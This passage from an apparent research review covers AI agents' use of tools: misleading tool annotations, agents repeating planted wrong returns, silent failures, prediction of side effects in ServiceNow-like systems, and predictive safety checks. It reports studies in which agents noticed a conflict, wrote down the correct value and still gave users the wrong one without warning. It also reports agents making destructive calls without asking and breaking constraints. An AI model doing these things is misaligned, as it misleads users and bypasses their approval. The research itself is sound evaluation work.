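Developers may have applied some of the labels behind the 5.4% in good faith. The protocol treats "destructive" as the opposite of "additive", and sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox. Yao and colleagues count sending messages as destructive because nobody can take them back. A developer who follows the protocol can therefore label an email tool non-destructive, and a gate that treats non-destructive tools as harmless will misclassify it.

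OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI partly avoids this problem. It was the only one of 41 open-source programs in the study that combined annotations to decide whether to ask for approval. It lets a tool labelled as non-destructive run without approval if the tool is also labelled as read-only or as not reaching outside systems. An email tool with accurate labels would therefore still require approval.

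The idempotent label is also easy to mistake for a sign of safety. In *SPECMEM*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that deleting a file twice leaves the same state as deleting it once, but deleting the wrong file is still a loss. Their system speeds up agents by guessing the next call from the user's earlier ones and sometimes running it before the model has confirmed it. Developers mark each tool as safe or unsafe to run early.

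In a simulation with 400 calls per run, executing every accepted guess led to an average of 124 wrong irreversible actions. Requiring high confidence in the guess reduced this to 40, and using developers' marks of which tools are safe reduced it to zero. The zero follows from the design, since the gate never runs a tool early if it is marked unsafe, and every mark in the simulation was correct. If a developer marked a payment tool as safe by mistake, the system would run its wrong guesses immediately.

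Even a correct label can fail to help, because a yes-or-no label shows that a tool destroys something but not what it destroys. If purge_drafts were correctly labelled destructive, the client would ask the employee to approve the deletion of old drafts, and the employee would approve it because they wanted those drafts deleted.

### Declaring what a tool reads and changes

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, use more detailed declarations. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office and online shop in which every tool belongs to one of four effect classes:

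- A pure tool computes its result from its arguments alone, such as the date of next Friday. The agent should not call it for a value it already knows.
- A read tool looks at stored information without changing it. The agent should not repeat the call unless something has been written in between.
- A write tool makes a change that someone can correct later, such as moving a meeting. The agent should first read what it is about to change.
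- A destructive tool makes a change that nobody can take back. This class includes sending an email and paying for an order, and the agent should ask the user first.

Each tool also has an idempotency label and a footprint, which lists the resources the tool reads and writes. For instance, the footprint of a tool that updates a calendar event contains only that event. A program can then replay an agent's calls and find unconfirmed deletions or duplicate writes without needing a human or a model to judge them.

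The declarations helped the researchers generate and check training examples. After training on a mixture of these and public examples, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, completed 99% of office tasks like those in its training, up from 53%. In the shop, whose tools were not in its training data, its completion rate rose from 74% to 83%. The model was never given the declarations, so the gain comes from the training data and does not show that a model behaves better when it is given a description of what its tools do.

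A separate experiment tested that more directly, and the effect was small. In 547 shop tasks, the trained model made 24 destructive calls without asking the user. When Kovalenko and Redchych added the effect class and idempotence to the tool descriptions, and also varied the tool names in part of the training data, the number fell to 19, which was not statistically significant. Before training, the model had made only 7. It seems that the model had learned to associate asking with the names of the office tools, and the declarations did little to make it ask in the shop tasks.

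All the models in the study had at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may make better use of declarations. The study also could not test wrong declarations, because the researchers wrote both the tools and their declarations.

A footprint for purge_drafts that listed image files would have warned the agent before the call. But the programmer who forgot that drafts and pages can share files would probably have left the images out of the footprint too. A declaration is more reliable than prose only if someone compares it with what the tool actually changes.

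### How much weight a description deserves

An agent should treat documentation as evidence about a tool's behaviour, and the strength of that evidence depends on who maintains it and how they test it. Careful writing alone may not be enough to make documentation accurate. Fan and colleagues found inconsistencies in 67.4% of the skills from GitHub and in 64.4% of those from a benchmark of skills written and reviewed by hand. The reviewed skills had fewer broken links and outdated dependencies, but a larger share of their errors came from documentation that described features missing from the code.

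Tests can find such errors if they run the tool and compare the result with its description, and maintainers repeat them whenever the code changes. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that developers maintain descriptions and code together, and that clients check tools for consistency before offering them to a model. If a tool later departs from its description, the client should disable it, rank it lower or switch to a safer alternative. An agent usually cannot see a maintainer's tests, so the people who choose its tools are better placed to check the descriptions and tell the agent which ones they have checked.

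Heavy use is a partial substitute for tests. If a popular command-line program did not do what its manual describes, many people would probably have noticed by now, so there is good reason to trust its main functions. A wrapper that one volunteer wrote last month has no such record of use, even if the service behind it is famous.

Statements about the same tool can also deserve different weight. Suppose the company's staff have used purge_drafts for a year. They would have noticed if old drafts had stayed in the list, so the statement that the tool deletes them is well supported. The unstated assumption that it changes nothing else has much less support, because few people would check the pictures on public pages after deleting drafts.

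## How readily agents accept wrong returns

An agent has to decide how far to trust what a tool returns, as well as its documentation. Sun and colleagues found in 2024 that models did worse at arithmetic with a broken calculator than with no calculator. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models with three kinds of tool, then tried several ways to make the models more careful.

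### How the researchers planted errors

In the search test, agents answered 418 factual questions. They wrote their own queries to a real search service, but another model rewrote the results to support a wrong answer before the agents saw them. The researchers prepared three wrong answers for each question. When the question was who leads the German government, the plausible error was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The unrelated error was the answer to another question, such as "11", and the invented error was a name such as "Teslan Fengrave".

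In the second test, agents had to summarize three documents from a collection of papers and novels. They could delegate the reading to a sub-agent, another language model that works on a task and reports back. The sub-agent returned a five-sentence summary in which the researchers had replaced one main claim with a false one. For example, in a summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, they replaced attention with convolution. In a variant, they added a false claim and left the true ones in place.

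The third tool was a code executor, which runs Python programs that the agent writes. Agents used it on 300 arithmetic problems with one operation each. After every successful run, the researchers replaced each number o in the output with

o′ = s × o × r or o′ = s × o ÷ r, where r = 1 + p/100.

p sets the size of the error, and s is either 1 or −1, so the tool returned the wrong sign on half of the problems. If the true result is 40 and p is 25, the agent sees 50 or 32, or the negative of one of these. p was between 1 and 100 in the main condition and between 101 and 10,000 in a second condition.

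The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer repeats the planted error, among runs where the error reached the agent. Agents use tools to find out what they do not know, so a high adoption rate does not by itself show that an agent trusts its tools too much. The override rate is therefore the adoption rate on items that the model gets right without a tool in at least two of three attempts.

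### How often agents repeated the errors

The table gives averages over the 14 models. The plausible error in the code test is the one with p up to 100.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption of plausible errors | Override by plausible errors | Adoption of other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% unrelated, 36.9% invented |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% added claim |
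| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% larger error |

No model resisted errors from all three tools. Muse Glimmer adopted 4.9% of the plausible errors from the code executor, but 67.7% of those from search. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems on its own, but still repeated the executor's wrong number in 60.4% of runs.

Agents were more likely to accept a wrong return if it looked plausible. They adopted an invented answer about three times as often as an unrelated one, perhaps because the invented answer was of the right kind, such as a made-up politician for a question about a chancellor. In the code test, they adopted 56.3% of wrong numbers that kept the correct sign and 14.7% of those with the sign reversed.

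Agents also adopted fewer errors on familiar subjects. They adopted errors in 24.0% of summaries of papers published before the models' training ended, compared with 55.4% for papers published afterwards. In search, they adopted 59.7% of plausible errors about facts that never change and 76.6% of those about facts that change quickly. Still, although all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results.

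The search figures probably overstate how unreasonable the agents were. The researchers rewrote the results of every query, so an agent that searched again found more support for the same error. Five results that agree are some reason to doubt one's memory. The code test is stronger evidence of overreliance, because arithmetic problems have one answer and the models could usually find it. An agent could also have exposed the fault by asking the executor to print 1, since the executor altered every number it printed and might have returned 1.25.

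The pattern persisted in harder tasks. When agents answered multiple-choice questions about long documents from a sub-agent's report, the override rate was 91.9%. But without the report, the models chose the right one of four options only 40.3% of the time, so many of the correct answers they gave up may have been lucky guesses. Other tasks combined two tools, one to find a fact and the other to calculate with it. When both tools returned errors, average accuracy fell from over 98% to 26.2% for one pair of tools and 19.8% for the other.

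Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models still adopted between 48.9% and 59.3% of the plausible errors, with override rates between 33.3% and 40.0%. The sample is too small to rank them. For example, the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%.

### Doubts that do not reach the user

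The reasoning that models write before their final answer suggests that they often notice something odd about a wrong return and repeat it anyway. Yang and colleagues had a model read this reasoning in runs where the agent adopted a plausible error. With the code executor, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of these runs. In 73.0% and 64.2% of the same runs, they wrote down the correct value but still gave the user the wrong one.

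Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted an error included a warning to the user. Most of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which warned in about half of its search answers. Without it, the share falls to 1.5%. The required format does not explain the low rate, because it fixed only the last line of the response and left room for a warning above it.

There is less evidence about the reasoning of other models. Qwen's developers expose the full reasoning text, whereas OpenAI and Google provide only summaries, which may leave out passing doubts. GPT-5.4-mini's summaries mention a conflict in 4.1% of the code runs in which it accepted the wrong return. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's mention one in 62.8% of the search runs with a readable summary, but only 43 of 519 runs had one. The label "conflict" is also broad, since it covers complaints about rounding or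 formatting.

The number of tool calls is less direct evidence than the reasoning, but it can be measured without access to the reasoning. Nearly every model called the code executor more often when it returned errors than when it worked. Many agents therefore seem to notice that something is wrong, try again, and accept the return anyway. Better detection would not be enough for these agents. A developer who can read the full reasoning could tell the user about the doubt even if the agent does not.

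### The same number from a tool and from a user

Yang and colleagues tested whether the source of an error matters by presenting the same plausible errors to six models in three ways: as a tool's return, as information from the user, and as a passage under the heading "Context".

| Kind of content | From the tool | From the user | Under "Context" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
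| Document summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Arithmetic results | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The source made little difference to the adoption rate for search results and summaries, apart from a rise under the "Context" heading. It mattered far more for arithmetic, where models accepted two in five wrong sums from a code executor but almost none from a user.

Models may accept wrong numbers from tools more readily because they treat computers as more reliable at arithmetic than people, which is sensible in general. But the two versions of the test also differed in their instructions. In the tool version, the prompt included an instruction to use the tool to solve the problem, which the model may have taken as an instruction to report what the tool returned. A model that receives a number from the user has no executor to rely on and has to do the calculation itself. Developers who test a model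 only by pasting wrong information into the prompt can therefore miss this problem, because a model can pass that test and still accept the same wrong number from a tool.

### Three prompts that ask for more care

Yang and colleagues tested three additions to the prompt. In "Compare", they told the agent to compare the return with what it already knew and with the task's constraints. In "Verify", they told it to make one substantially different check if the return conflicted with its knowledge. In "Disclose", they told it to report conflicting claims to the user and explain which it used. Each table cell gives the adoption rate for plausible errors, then the accuracy when the tool returned correct information.

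| Prompt | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

The Compare prompt reduced adoption of wrong returns the most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made agents less accurate when those tools were right. The Verify prompt reduced adoption somewhat less but barely lowered accuracy, so Yang and colleagues recommend starting with it. All the improvements were modest. Even with the best of the three prompts, agents repeated two thirds of the plausible search errors.

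Almost all of the loss in search accuracy under Compare came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models changed by less than one point. Qwen3-30B also received altered search results on only 204 questions, compared with about 378 per run under the ordinary prompt. It seems to have responded to the instruction by searching less and answering from memory, which is unreliable for recent facts.

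The Verify prompt cut the rate at which GPT-5.4-nano adopted wrong arithmetic from 60.4% to 31.3%, but had no effect on the same model in search. The search test may understate the prompt's value, because an agent that followed it could only find more rewritten results, whereas a real fault in one database would usually leave other sources intact.

### Labels, training and steering

A search provider could also label its results. When Yang and colleagues labeled altered results as having low reliability and told six models to consider the label, average adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.3%, compared with 74.9% for the label "high". Naming a source, such as Reuters or Reddit, lowered adoption by three to four points, with little difference between sources. When the prompt did not tell the models to consider the labels, none of the labels had a statistically significant effect on average. The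 researchers labeled only wrong results, so the experiment does not measure how much accuracy an agent loses when a correct result is labeled "low". A provider would also need to know which of its results are unreliable.

Further training gave mixed results. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate successful runs. One version used only runs with correct returns, and the other used a mixture that included runs in which the model resisted a wrong return. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of responses to prefer the one that resists the wrong return. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) rewards the model when the answers it produces are correct. The table shows the change in adoption of search errors, followed by the change in accuracy with correct returns, both in percentage points.

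| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, correct returns only | −1.2 / −1.2 | +12.1 / −11.0 | −6.1 / −7.2 |
| Fine-tuning, with examples of resistance | −4.5 / −2.2 | +9.7 / −8.9 | +4.4 / −3.6 |
| DPO | −4.8 / −1.7 | −1.4 / −0.7 | −1.1 / −0.2 |
| GRPO | −2.5 / −0.7 | +2.4 / +0.2 | +0.8 / 0.0 |

Only DPO reduced adoption in all three models, but most of its effects were within the margin of error. Fine-tuning made GPT-OSS-20B worse in both respects. When Yang and colleagues also trained Gemma-4-12B to imitate a teacher model's answers, its accuracy with correct returns fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and it adopted slightly more errors. Training might still be a remedy, because the fine-tuning and DPO sets contained only a few hundred examples. The fine-tuning examples also came from Qwen, which may explain why they suited the other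 models poorly.

The last remedy, activation steering, changes the numbers inside a model while it is writing. The researchers first trained a simple classifier on these numbers, recorded just after the code executor's first return, to tell correct returns from wrong ones in runs where the agent accepted both. The classifier scored at least 0.993 for each of three models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model therefore contains information that separates the two cases even when the agent accepts a wrong return, although the classifier may partly rely on superficial clues such as an unexpected minus sign.

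Yang and colleagues then calculated the average difference between the model's internal states on wrong and correct returns, and added a multiple of it to those states while the model wrote. With a small multiple, Qwen3-30B's adoption of wrong returns fell from 58% to 45%, and its accuracy with correct returns stayed at 100%. A multiple four times as large cut adoption to 3%, but accuracy with correct returns fell to 10%. In Gemma-4-31B, the small multiple lowered adoption by three percentage points and accuracy with wrong returns from 17% to 7%. The model mostly replaced the tool's wrong answers with other wrong answers.

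### When the right answer is to follow the tool

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a return it should have used. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measures this with 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the agent needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that differs from the one the model probably remembers. For example, a model whose training data suggests a share price of about $180 receives a quote of $247.83, which it should report. The other 250 tasks call for general explanations, which the agent should give without using a tool.

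Seventeen of the 19 models in the main comparison ignored a return in only 0.67% to 5.48% of the tasks that needed a tool. Two older models did so more often, Llama-3.1-70B in 11.17% and Llama-3.1-8B in 30.43%. Skipping the tool altogether was a more common failure. Even the best model, Grok 4.3, used the tool and reported its return faithfully in only 86.33% of tasks, mostly because it made no valid call in 11.80%.

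The prompt helps explain why so few models ignored returns. For the finance tasks, Soni told the models that "the tool return is ground truth" and called this the most important rule. They were to report the tool's value even if it contradicted what they remembered, and to voice any doubt only afterwards. The low rates therefore show that models can follow a tool against their expectations when told to, but not how they weigh a surprising return without such an instruction.

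Soni's test and the main test by Yang and colleagues have three models in common. GPT-5.4-mini ignored the return in 5.48% of Soni's tasks and adopted 72.0% of the plausible search errors in Yang and colleagues' test. The figures are 4.30% and 61.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 2.68% and 66.0% for Gemma-4-31B. The prompts and questions differ, so the percentages are not closely comparable. But all three models look reliable in Soni's test and accept most of the errors in the other, as one would expect if they follow tools most of the time.

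### Why "trust your tools less" is not enough

In both tests the agent remembers one value and receives another from the tool. Suppose it follows the tool with probability q in every such conflict, whichever value is correct. It then adopts wrong returns with probability q and ignores correct ones with probability 1 − q, so no value of q does well in both tests. For example, if an instruction to trust tools less lowers q from 70% to 50%, the agent will adopt fewer errors, but it will ignore 50% of the correct returns that conflict with its memory instead of 30%.

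To do better in both situations, the agent needs evidence that differs between them. Sometimes the type of fact provides that evidence. A share price changes every day, so a remembered price is weak evidence against a fresh quote, but a memory of which animal was first in orbit doesn't go out of date. An agent can also redo a calculation or find a separate source. Verify presumably had a better balance than Compare because it prompts the agent to gather new evidence, not just to doubt the return.

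How much doubting a tool hurts an agent also depends on the agent's own ability. The models could solve 85.3% of the arithmetic problems unaided, so comparing the executor's output with their own result did no harm when the executor was right. They knew only 54.7% of the answers in the search test. An agent that rejects a correct search result often has nothing better to replace it with.

The accuracy figures for the three prompts probably understate this harm. When the tool's return was correct, it often matched the model's memory, and in those cases doubting the tool does no harm. Soni's tasks consist of conflicts in which the model should trust the tool over its memory. They would be a harder test for a prompt like Compare, but neither study included that combination.

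### Noticing a fault and recovering from it

An agent that notices a wrong return still has to recover from it. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that measures how often agents recover from a fault. It contains 400 tasks that use simulated tools, such as finding a share price and converting it to euros. The researchers made one of the tools on the agent's path fail, either loudly or silently. The failure was either temporary, so that a second call would work, or permanent. To recover, the agent has to try again, use another tool, or stop if there is no alternative.

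Even when the prompt warned that tools might fail, agents recovered from 81.4% of temporary loud failures but only about 27.7% of temporary silent ones. For permanent failures, the rates were 38.1% and about 17.6%. These rates do not measure detection directly, since an agent may notice a fault and then choose the wrong response. But the required response is the same for loud and silent failures, so if agents that notice a silent failure recover as often as they do after an error message, they notice between a third and a half of silent failures.

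The warning helped some models far more than others. On tasks with a temporary silent failure, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate from 6.75% to 43.25%, while MiniMax-M2.7's stayed at about 9%. Gemini's gain is much larger than any that Yang and colleagues achieved with their prompts in search. One likely reason is that an agent that became suspicious in ToolMaze could get the right value from a second call. Zhu and colleagues describe using the warning only in tasks with a fault, so their test does not show whether it causes needless doubt when tools work.

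*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence on this point. The benchmark has 327 shopping tasks and 1,665 tools, some of which the researchers replaced with faulty ones. In one example, a tool that should look up a refund returns the status "tuna". GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.90% with no tools replaced to 11.36% in the most severe condition. But that condition also left only the longest route to the answer, so an agent could recognise every faulty tool and still fail to find that route.

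### Whether larger models are more sceptical

Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer errors. Gemma-4-31B had a lower adoption rate than Gemma-4-12B in search (66.0% versus 78.9%) and with the sub-agent (22.5% versus 61.4%), but their rates were nearly the same with the code executor. GPT-OSS-120B adopted fewer errors than GPT-OSS-20B with search and the sub-agent, but slightly more with code.

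*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) reports the opposite trend. Its agents, Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, had to assign each scientific paper to one of 40 subjects. Their tool was a graph neural network, a model that classified each paper partly by its citation links to others. The smallest agent, with 0.5 billion (0.5B) parameters, could barely use the tool. The agent's answer matched the network's about 60% of the time for the 1.5B model, 97% for the 3B model and 98% for the 7B model.

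The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Yang and colleagues counted only wrong returns, while Wang and Vemuri counted agreement with all returns, including correct ones. When the 1.5B model departed from the network, it usually made things worse, and its accuracy was 12 to 28 points below the network's. Agreement may have risen largely because the 3B model was better at using the tool, and it hardly changed between 3B and 7B.

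The agents in the graph study were also less capable without tools. On its own, the 7B model classified between 16% and 42% of papers correctly, depending on how similar the linked papers were, while the network it used as a tool managed between 30% and 71%. An agent that weak is usually right to prefer the tool. Finally, the studies tested models in different size ranges. Wang and Vemuri stopped at 7B, and the smallest model of known size in the main test by Yang and colleagues had 12B. Deference could rise with size while models learn to use tools and fall once they know enough to contradict them, but no single experiment has covered the whole range.

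Other model families deferred less to the network. With an English prompt, Mistral-7B agreed with it on 53% of papers and OLMo-2-7B on 60%, compared with 98% for Qwen2.5-7B. Deferring less did not help them, since they were right only 32% and 36% of the time in this comparison, while the network was right 49% of the time.

ToolMaze suggests that models get better at recovering from faults as they get larger, but slowly. Across six models with downloadable weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.85 points in completing fault-free tasks but only 4.88 points in recovering from faults. These estimates are rough because they come from so few models, made by different developers.

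The 7B model in the graph study still lost accuracy by deferring to the network. Among papers whose neighbours mostly shared their subject, an agent that could look up the neighbours' subjects was right 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the agent that followed the network. A separate call returned a score for how likely the network's answer was to be wrong. In 83% of cases, the 7B agent made only one call, for the predicted subject, and never requested the score.

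Wang and Vemuri then tried to build the missing judgement into a separate program, which chose between the network's answer and the alternatives. It could use the network's confidence, the number of links, and two measures of how far the neighbouring papers agreed. The best rule they found raised accuracy from 48.1% to 53.7%. A program that picked the right answer whenever it was available would have reached 65.6%, so those four signals were not enough to achieve most of the possible gain.

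## Predicting what a call will change

An agent at least sees a wrong return value and can doubt it, but many of the changes a write call makes never appear in what it returns. The agent will notice those changes only if it looks for them, and to know where to look, it needs an idea of what the call should and shouldn't change.

### A prediction for purge_drafts

Before a write, an agent can list the records it expects to change, the records it expects to stay the same, and the observations that would prove it wrong. Suppose the agent in the purge_drafts example first searches for drafts last edited before 6 September 2026 and finds 212. From the tool's documentation, it might write:

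- **Will change:** these 212 drafts disappear.
- **Will stay the same:** newer drafts and all published pages.
- **Would prove this wrong:** the tool reports a number other than 212, an old draft remains, a newer draft is missing, or the record of a published page has changed.

After the call, nothing listed on the last line has happened, and the public pages are still missing pictures. A page's record contains only a link to each picture, so the record looks the same even though the picture file is gone.

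To find the gap, the agent has to check what the drafts are connected to and what else uses the same things. For example, the 212 drafts might use 340 files, 18 of which also appear on published pages (the numbers are invented). The agent still has no reason to think that purge_drafts deletes files, but it can now list the 18 shared files among the things that should stay, and "a shared file no longer opens" among the observations that would prove its prediction wrong. The prediction is still mistaken, but the agent will find that out when it opens one of the shared files after the call.

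Researchers often score such predictions by how far they overlap with what happened. If P is the set of predicted changes and A is the set of actual changes, then

overlap = |P ∩ A| / |P ∪ A|,

the number of changes in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In the example, the agent predicted 212 deletions and the tool made 552, so the overlap is 212/552, or about 38%. Missed changes lower the score, and so do predicted changes that never happen. The score ignores importance, however. The 322 files that no published page used lower it far more than the 18 that visitors will miss.

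### Which records a filter will match

An agent can get even the first line of the list wrong, because it may misjudge which records its request selects. *MongoBench* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with MongoDB, a widely used database. It gave four models a small collection of records and a filter, the condition that picks out records, and asked for the exact set of matches. A real MongoDB server supplied the correct answers.

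GPT-5.5 was right on 92.1% of the 300 questions, Claude Opus 4.8 on 85.1%, DeepSeek's reasoning model on 72.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 70.1%. Three of these models had written the questions, and each got between 10% and 31% of its own wrong, so a model that can write a filter can still be wrong about what it will match.

The questions were deliberately hard, each combining three or four of MongoDB's documented quirks, so the error rates for everyday filters are probably lower. For example, a filter for values "greater than null" matches nothing, but a reader can easily take it to mean "not empty", because null marks an empty value.

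When a filter selects records to delete, it matters whether the agent lists too many or too few. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini were wrong, they usually listed too many records, which would cause a false alarm. Claude Opus 4.8 more often listed too few, and an agent that does this will delete records it never considered.

An agent can mostly avoid the problem by running a filter in a read before using it in a write. Given a tool that does this, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 answered every question correctly. Gemini answered only 92.1% correctly, partly because it sometimes changed the filter while copying it into the tool. In one case it added quotation marks to a field name, and the database correctly reported that no record had a field with that name.

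The search for old drafts likewise previews a call to purge_drafts. It shows which drafts match the date, but not what else happens when they are deleted.

### World of Workflows

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies changes that a write triggers beyond those requested. Its test system runs on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage IT requests, equipment and staff accounts. The system contains over 4,000 business rules, which are scripts that run when a record changes, and 55 active workflows, which carry out longer procedures. Agents use it through tools that mainly return whether the call worked.

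In one example, an agent has to assign two assets, D and E, to a user, and must not give anyone an asset that requires a higher security clearance than they have. Two workflows that the agent can't see are also running. One lowers a user's clearance by one level when the user holds more than three assets. The other takes away any assets the user is no longer cleared for when their clearance changes. Suppose the user has clearance level 3 and already holds three assets, and that D and E both require level 3.

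1. The agent assigns D, and the return says success.
2. The user now holds four assets, so the first workflow lowers their clearance to level 2.
3. The second workflow removes D, along with any other asset of the user's that requires level 3.
4. The agent still assumes level 3 and assigns E. The return says success again, but this assignment breaks the clearance rule.

Every call returned accurate information, and each would have been fine without the workflows. To avoid the mistake, the agent had to know in advance that a user who gets a fourth asset loses a clearance level.

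The benchmark has 234 tasks. In 67 of them, a model reads a sequence of one to five actions and predicts every resulting change in the database, including the table, field, and old and new values. The results table shows the average overlap between predicted and actual changes, and the share of predictions that were right in every detail.

| Model | Average overlap | Entirely right |
|---|---|---|
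| GPT-5.1 | 18% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 8.1% |

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted far too few changes. This is understandable, because one sample log lists 88 changes in four tables. Models did best on changes to user accounts, where the overlap between predicted and actual changes was above 50%, and poorly on the knowledge base and the product catalogue.

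The low scores reflect missing information at least as much as poor reasoning, though Gupta and colleagues conclude that models lack an understanding of how such systems behave. The models received the structure of the tables, descriptions of the tools and a few examples, but never saw the rules. They could not have worked out by reasoning alone that this particular company lowers people's clearance after a fourth asset.

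Another 67 tasks require identifying the actions that led to given changes, and 50 require identifying which action in a sequence broke a constraint. In the remaining 50, an agent carries out the work itself. For these, the researchers compared agents that saw only the normal returns with agents that also received, after each call, a log of every database change.

| Model | Completed the task, returns only → with log | Completed it without breaking a constraint |
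|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% → 32% | 2% → 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% → 42% | 6% → 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% → 58% | 4% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% → 36% | 8% → 14% |

The log helped every model, especially with the constraints. It also helped them find violations, and GPT-5.1's accuracy there rose from 4% to 42%. The percentages are rough because each of the 50 tasks is worth two points and the tasks are variations on ten templates. Experts designed those templates as traps, so the results show how badly agents can do when hidden rules matter, but are little evidence of how often such rules matter in ordinary work.

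The log also can't replace a prediction, because it arrives after the change. It raised the cost per task by about 60% to 190%, and many companies would not give an agent access to such a log. Even with the log, the best model completed only 30% of tasks without a violation. The agents lost track of records that had changed several times, and they generally didn't try to undo violations that the log revealed.

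### Reading the rules before predicting

ServiceNow stores its business rules as records, so an agent with the right permissions can read them. In *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (May 2026), Nair, Bechard and colleagues compared two ways of obtaining these rules. Most of the researchers work for ServiceNow.

One way is a learned world model, a language model trained on records of past actions and the changes that followed. The researchers collected 27,243 such records from 64 invented companies and used them to train three open models. The other way, which the researchers call a discovery agent, needs no training. Given a proposed action, it can make up to 15 queries to look up the business rules for the affected table, the current state of the record, the permitted values and any deadlines attached to the task. It then works out which rules will run and lists the resulting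 changes, without carrying out the action.

To compare the two, the researchers built CascadeBench, in which one action sets off a chain of three to seven rules. The tables are invented, so a model can't rely on what it remembers about ServiceNow. The correct answers come from running each action on a live system and logging what changes. A prediction counts as correct only if it also gets the new value right.

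| How the model gets the rules | Overlap with the actual changes |
|---|---|
| No rules, four leading models | 10–11% |
| No rules, three learned world models | 10–12% |
| Leading models look the rules up | 30–32% |
| Leading models receive the relevant rules | 38–42% |

Looking up the rules roughly tripled the score, recovering most of the benefit of being given them. The learned world models did hardly better than models without that training, although they had learned the companies in their training data well. With the rules supplied, Gemma-4-31B scored 91.6% on new cases similar to the training data and about 41% on CascadeBench.

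This works only if the agent is good at looking things up. When the three trained models could query the system, Qwen3.6-27B rose from 9.7% to 28.8%, but Gemma-4-31B rose only from 12.2% to 12.5%.

The gain was also smaller on World of Workflows. Reading the rules raised Claude Opus 4.6's overlap from 39.5% to 44.8% for a single action and from 10.5% to 19.9% for five. At five actions, the agent is still wrong about most of what will happen.

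Some errors remain even when a model is given every relevant rule. Nair and colleagues analysed two such predictions by hand. In one, marking an invoice as matched triggered six rules and changed 44 fields. The model predicted 22 changes, 15 of them correctly. It followed the first two rules well but missed nearly all the effects of the later ones, including all 17 changes to the invoice's line items. Where a rule looped over several records, the model expected only one of them to change. It also tended to leave out new records or list only a few of their fields.

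Two cases can't show how common these errors are, but they suggest where an agent should be most careful. A rule that deletes every file attached to every deleted draft is a loop of this kind, and it runs one step after the change the user asked for.

An agent can't read the rules for purge_drafts, because the tool deletes files through its own code, which the agent can't see. ServiceNow is unusual in letting customers read so much of what determines its behaviour, and even there an administrator may block an agent's access. Nair and colleagues point out that the discovery agent must then predict without the rules. Some outcomes also depend on the order in which the platform runs its rules. When two rules wrote different values to the same field, predictions were less accurate even with both rules supplied.

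### Whether predictions make agents safer

A better prediction is useful only if the agent then acts differently. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this in November 2026 with four models. In most of their tests, the same model played both agent and predictor. As predictor, it read a proposed action and the safety rules, and estimated the risk that the action would break one. The researchers compared three arrangements:

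- With no prediction, the agent simply acts.
- With optional prediction, the agent may ask for a forecast and is free to ignore it.
- With a required check, a program blocks any action whose predicted risk is too high and returns the explanation, and the agent has to propose something else.

The first set of tasks consisted of digital workflows that limited which tools, records and information the agent could use. Each cell gives the safety score, then the completion score, both out of 100.

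| Model | No prediction | Optional prediction | Required check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Optional predictions made two models slightly safer and two slightly less safe. The required check raised all four models' safety scores by 3 to 10 points, a better result than the paper's title suggests. The check also clearly lowered completion for GLM and GPT-5.6 Terra.

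The paper's title fits the results better in the second set of tasks, which took place in a simulated household. When the check was required, the share of tasks that Gemini finished with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0%, but the other three models did slightly or clearly worse than with no prediction.

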